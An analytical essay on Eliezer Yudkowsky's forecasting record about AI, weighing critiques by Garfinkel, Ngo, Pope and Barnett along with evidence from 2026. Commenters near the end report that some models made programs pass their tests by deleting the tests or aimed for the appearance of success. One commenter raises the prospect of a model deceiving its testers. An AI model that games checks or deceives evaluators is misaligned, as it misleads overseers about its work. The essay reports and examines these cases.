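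Yudkowsky's usual reason for treating fast AI progress as bad news is that it leaves less time to prepare. This can be true even if the speed of progress is no evidence of how hard alignment is. Suppose solving alignment will take 10, 20 or 40 more years, each equally likely. Researchers then have a two in three chance of finishing in time if dangerous AI is 30 years away, but only a one in three chance if it is 15 years away, which doubles the risk of being too late.

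By the same arithmetic, speed matters less to someone who is already very pessimistic, because they have little room to become more worried. Someone sure that solving alignment will take at least 50 years expects to be too late in both cases. So the faster Yudkowsky thinks people could solve it, the more his surprise about capabilities should worry him.

His other reason is that capabilities have grown through systems nobody understands, which would add to the work itself. But researchers can also experiment on those systems, and they may get further with 15 years and a working language model than with 30 years and only a theory. Yudkowsky doubts that this will be enough, because he expects only one attempt at a superhuman AI.

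## The predictions that proved too gloomy or too early

Ben Garfinkel wrote *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* in 2022, soon after Yudkowsky began saying publicly that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel worried that newcomers were taking this on trust. He gave misaligned AI a low-to-mid single-digit percentage chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, which he still called extremely high. To argue that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who had thought hard about the subject, he collected forecasts by Yudkowsky that he considered dramatic and overconfident. In nearly all of them, Yudkowsky expected a danger too soon or with too much certainty.

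### Nanotechnology and the first AI forecasts

In 1999, at about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought somebody would almost certainly misuse it on purpose, and that humanity would probably die out unless a superintelligence came first.

This fear set the schedule for his work on AI. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), he proposed an institute that would help create a smarter-than-human AI by 2010, preferably by 2005, before a war could be fought with nanotechnology. In case that failed, he wanted people to start designing space stations where some of humanity could survive. But he called 2010 a deadline rather than the most likely date, and he said AI and nanotechnology might both advance more slowly.

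Nobody has built such machines, so the forecast was far too gloomy. But it wasn't about AI, so strictly it doesn't count against Yudkowsky's claim about his errors on AI. Garfinkel included it because it closely resembles what Yudkowsky believes now, with a different technology causing the deaths.

Forecasts of extinction are also hard to score fairly. If one comes true, nobody is left to record it, so every such forecast we can look back on has either failed or is still open. A list of them will make the forecasters look too pessimistic, however good they were. The nanotechnology guess is a fairer test than most because it also predicted when the machines themselves would arrive.

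Yudkowsky's early dates for AI were also wrong. In *Re: Posthuman Politics*, a mailing-list message from October 2001, his probability curve for the Singularity (the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence) peaked between 2008 and 2010 and fell below 5% at 2005 and 2020. He assumed that there would be no catastrophe such as a nuclear war and that his institute would exist. Three months later, in *Re: When Singularity?*, he gave the range as 2005 to 2020, with 2008 to 2015 more likely. Garfinkel quotes a 2001 version of the prediction in which Yudkowsky's own team would build the AI.

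If Yudkowsky meant that there was less than a 5% chance of still waiting in 2020, this was a bad miss. By the scoring rule that Christiano used for the Olympiad wager, someone who had called it an even bet would have gained at least

log₂(0.5 / 0.05) ≈ 3.3 bits

on him, more than three times what Yudkowsky gained on Christiano. (He may have meant the chance for each single year, which would make the miss smaller.)

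In terms of capabilities, this was an error toward pessimism, since dangerous AI came later than Yudkowsky predicted. But he wasn't gloomy about it at the time, because he wanted the Singularity, and he predicted an early date partly because he thought highly of his own team.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky wrote that a mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding, and that building one would take a whole industry. This is much closer to what happened than his later view that a small team could do it. After he co-founded the institute in 2000, he added a note saying that a private research team might be able to do it after all.

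In January 2001, in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky said he had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. He reasoned that neurons are very slow, running at about 200 cycles a second, and that a computer that slow would need a massive number of processors just to run a spreadsheet. He concluded that much of the brain's bulk might only be making up for its slowness.

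The institute then promoted its own programming language, Flare. By 2005, Yudkowsky was telling would-be programmers that his latest theory might let the project use fewer people, provided they were brilliant. Garfinkel thinks this work has had little clear use in AI development. When he debated Hanson in 2008, Yudkowsky still expected a small team with modest hardware to make the breakthrough.

Yudkowsky has both overestimated and underestimated the speed of AI progress. In 2001 he expected superhuman AI much too early, but two decades later GPT-4 was more capable than he had thought its method could make it.

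### Youth and cherry-picking

Garfinkel accepted that it might be unfair to bring up something Yudkowsky wrote at 20. He did so anyway because Yudkowsky had already thought a great deal about nanotechnology, and because Garfinkel knew many people in their early twenties and expected their current style of thinking to predict their later style. Yudkowsky has since disavowed everything he wrote before 2003. But Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's essays about his early mistakes mainly explained why he had taken so long to worry about AI, and did not address his failed forecasts.

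One commenter thought that if a critic has to go back 15 years for examples of clear mistakes, anyone who assumed Yudkowsky was wrong about everything should think better of him. Another replied that the lack of recent failures means little if Yudkowsky has made few checkable predictions since then.

Garfinkel also said that he had cherry-picked his examples. He wrote that a complete survey would surely make Yudkowsky look better, and that choosing examples this way is normally bad practice. He defended doing so here by arguing that Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often drew attention to his own successes.

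One reader objected with a story about Alice, whom everybody considers extremely moral. Someone hires an investigator to find every bad thing she has done and publishes the list. Her admirers never thought she was perfect, and if they had expected a longer list, they should now admire her more. To learn anything from the list, they would need to know how hard the investigator looked, how many bad things they should have expected, and how much good she had done.

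This is a strong objection to using Garfinkel's list to measure how often Yudkowsky is wrong. But it doesn't save the claim that nearly all his errors are in one direction, because a few clear errors in the other direction are enough to refute that claim, no matter how they were found.

### Original thinkers and good forecasters

Richard Ngo, who had pressed Yudkowsky in 2021 about surprises, defended him in a comment on Garfinkel's essay. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but called a mixed record "the price of entry" for breaking new ground and said that most people without a mixed record have never made a big claim. He thought people should give more weight to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views than to almost anyone else's, but less weight to his exact probabilities.

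The alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied that exact probabilities can matter enormously. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the probability of doom from AI at 99.99%. Someone who believed that would think preventing a lethal pandemic mattered in only one world in 10,000, since AI would kill everyone in the rest. Someone who put the probability below 50% would discount the same work by less than a factor of two.

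Ngo answered that nobody should adopt Yudkowsky's estimates question by question. He would give Yudkowsky's whole outlook a share of the available money and effort, perhaps 15 or 20%, and spend it on whatever that outlook implies matters most. Shah pointed out that the question then becomes how large the share should be, and that a record of predictions is relevant to setting it.

Ngo makes a good case for reading Yudkowsky, and Garfinkel didn't dispute that Yudkowsky is unusually innovative. But his originality isn't evidence of which way his forecasts have missed, so we need to check the forecasts themselves.

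### GANs and the difficulty of engineering

Quintin Pope's example in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* is smaller and more technical. Christiano had proposed an approach to alignment in which AI systems recursively supervise other AI systems. Yudkowsky didn't expect anything so complicated to work on the first try with only six months spent on stabilizing it. He said that in a world where it did, GANs, a method for training image generators, would have worked on the first try too, and he assumed they hadn't.

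Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, says they did, with less than 24 hours of work.

The success of GANs has to count at least a little against Yudkowsky's view that clever new methods tend to fail, because he was using their supposed failure as evidence for it. It doesn't show that Christiano's idea would work. Yudkowsky had said only that if the idea worked, GANs would have worked too, and the reverse doesn't follow.

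This is one method, and engineers had many failures that nobody wrote up. Still, Yudkowsky was wrong here, and the engineering looks easier than he thought. He told *Bankless* that this kind of mistake would be surprising.

### What the public and governments would do

People who expect doom were "far too pessimistic about governance before ChatGPT", according to a LessWrong commenter who had argued with Yudkowsky about governance at the time. The commenter thinks these pessimists should have learned more from this mistake, including that they trust their own theories too much.

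Yudkowsky himself said he may have been too pessimistic about public support for halting AI development. In the spring of 2023, *Time* published his article calling for a halt to large AI training runs. In an interview the next day, he said he had thought governments were very unlikely to adopt a halt and had assumed the idea had no popular support. "Maybe I assumed incorrectly," he said, because friends kept telling him that people outside the technology industry were more open to it than the people he had been talking to.

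This was an error toward pessimism about society, and without it he might have made a public appeal sooner. But he had been wrong about what people would listen to, and governments can listen without acting. Another LessWrong user, who had been gloomy about policy from about 2018 to 2021, conceded the mistake but still thought governments would likely do something catastrophically counterproductive. This user also resolved to put less trust in Yudkowsky's rhetoric about how the world works when it lacked a clear model.

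### Whether alignment has proved easier than he expected

The errors about dates and public opinion matter less than the dispute over alignment, because Yudkowsky's forecast of extinction depends mainly on alignment. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, made the best-known case that alignment has gone better than expected.

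Yudkowsky had used a story about a genie to illustrate the old worry that it is very hard to tell a machine everything we care about. You want your mother out of a burning building, so you wish for her to be farther from its center, and the genie throws her out of it. You also cared about her surviving unhurt, and about many other things you didn't think to mention. Nate Soares made a similar point in 2017 with Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods.

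Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 mostly does what people mean. It gives sensible answers to moral questions and can distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person. He argued that people at MIRI should therefore think alignment is somewhat easier than they used to believe.

The usual reply is that they never doubted a superintelligence would understand human values, only that it would care about them, much as a con artist may know exactly what his victim wants without caring about the victim.

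Barnett had expected this reply and agreed with its premise. His argument concerns a step between understanding and caring, which MIRI called value identification. Solving it requires a procedure people can use to judge how good any outcome is. A machine that privately understands our values doesn't provide this, since it might lie or stay silent. Barnett thinks GPT-4 comes close to providing such a procedure, because anyone can ask it about an outcome. He quotes earlier writing by Yudkowsky and Soares that treats value identification as a hard problem, separate from making a machine care about our values.

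The quotations support Barnett's account of the history. He also found that in 2010 Yudkowsky had praised a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If machines had learned language so soon before becoming that powerful, nobody would have had time to use the skill for alignment. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, has said that neither he nor Yudkowsky predicted AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. In making this mistake, Yudkowsky was too hopeful about how slowly capabilities would advance and too gloomy about value identification.

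Yudkowsky has since added a note to the genie essay. According to a commenter on Barnett's post, the note says the essay is only about how much information it takes to describe human values. The commenter found this implausible.

A better defense is that a judge as good as an ordinary person may not be good enough for a superintelligence, because the judge's rare mistakes matter more the harder a machine searches for high scores. Suppose there are a million possible plans, and ten of them are excellent. The judge recognizes all ten but also mistakes 1,000 terrible plans for excellent ones. It rates 99.9% of the plans correctly, yet a machine that picks at random among those rated excellent will choose a terrible one about 99% of the time.

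Yudkowsky seems to have been too pessimistic about getting a usable description of what people want. Barnett doesn't claim to have shown more than that, and he says he isn't arguing that GPT-4 cares about human values.

### The evidence from 2026

In 2022, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect that AI will kill everyone. A LessWrong writer who reread it in 2026 still agreed with most of the list but was much less impressed than before. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI trained to solve the problems we want solved would easily become able to solve problems we don't want solved. The writer replied that companies now spend billions on training for particular tasks, and that a model improves at those tasks much faster than at others. The writer also noted that current AI agents let people interrupt them and change their instructions, which pessimists had expected to be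 difficult.

Commenters disputed both points. One said that companies train AI hardest in software engineering, which is among the skills we should least want it to have, and that each new generation of models improves at nearly everything. Another thought it too early to judge whether AI will accept correction, because today's systems don't pursue goals very coherently.

The writer complained more broadly that Yudkowsky relies on phrases like "sufficiently powerful", so that no existing model can count as evidence against his predictions. This is a fair criticism of his record, since he can't earn credit for predictions that nobody could have checked, but it doesn't show that the predictions are false.

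The commenters also described some less comforting behavior. One recalled that earlier models sometimes made a program pass its tests by deleting them. The same commenter said that current models do this less often, but another said that they still tend to aim for the appearance of success.

These models' behavior looks more like following instructions too literally than like deception. They produced the passing result, but not in the way people meant. That counts against the idea that models now reliably do what people mean, but it isn't evidence that they were hiding aims of their own.

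In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right. It attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

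If a model is safe only because it is weak, its good record is little evidence of what a stronger one would do. A model that can't take over has little to gain from trying, whatever its aims. AI companies hope to manage this risk by making each model only slightly more capable than the last and improving their safety methods as they go. A commenter on the *AGI Ruin* review replied that the danger might stay near zero for many models and then appear suddenly, when one becomes able to deceive its testers without getting caught.

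Good behavior by today's AI is still some evidence against doom. Suppose the chance of seeing it is 90% if alignment is manageable and 60% if superintelligence will be fatal. Seeing it should then divide the odds of doom by 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. Someone who put the chance of doom at 50% should lower it to 40%, but someone at 95% should lower it only to about 93%.

Yudkowsky could say that good behavior is equally likely whether or not he is right, so it shouldn't change his view. But then he can't count bad behavior, such as deleting the tests, as confirmation.

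### What a fair sample would need

Garfinkel chose his examples to show overconfidence, but the examples of errors toward optimism were also selected. Yudkowsky brought up the debate with Hanson and his surprise at GPT-4 while explaining why he was worried. Someone who fears fast progress probably remembers surprisingly fast progress better than surprisingly slow progress.

Anyone assembling a fair sample of Yudkowsky's forecasts would have to choose which writings to search before looking at their contents. They might take every checkable forecast from his mailing-list messages, essays, debates and bets over a fixed period, including the ones that came true. They would record how confident he was and whether each forecast concerned capabilities, alignment or society. People who didn't know who had made the forecasts could then judge the outcomes. Misses with a common cause would count roughly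 as one, and comparing his forecasts with other people's from the same years would show whether his errors were unusual.

The sample would contain plenty about capabilities and very little about alignment. One exception is a question Yudkowsky posted on a prediction market in September 2022. He asked whether, by the end of 2026, researchers would understand any useful pattern inside a language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to scientists in 2006. He bet the probability down to 25%. Even this is hard to score, because the answer could be no even if researchers understood the models well but found only familiar ideas inside them.
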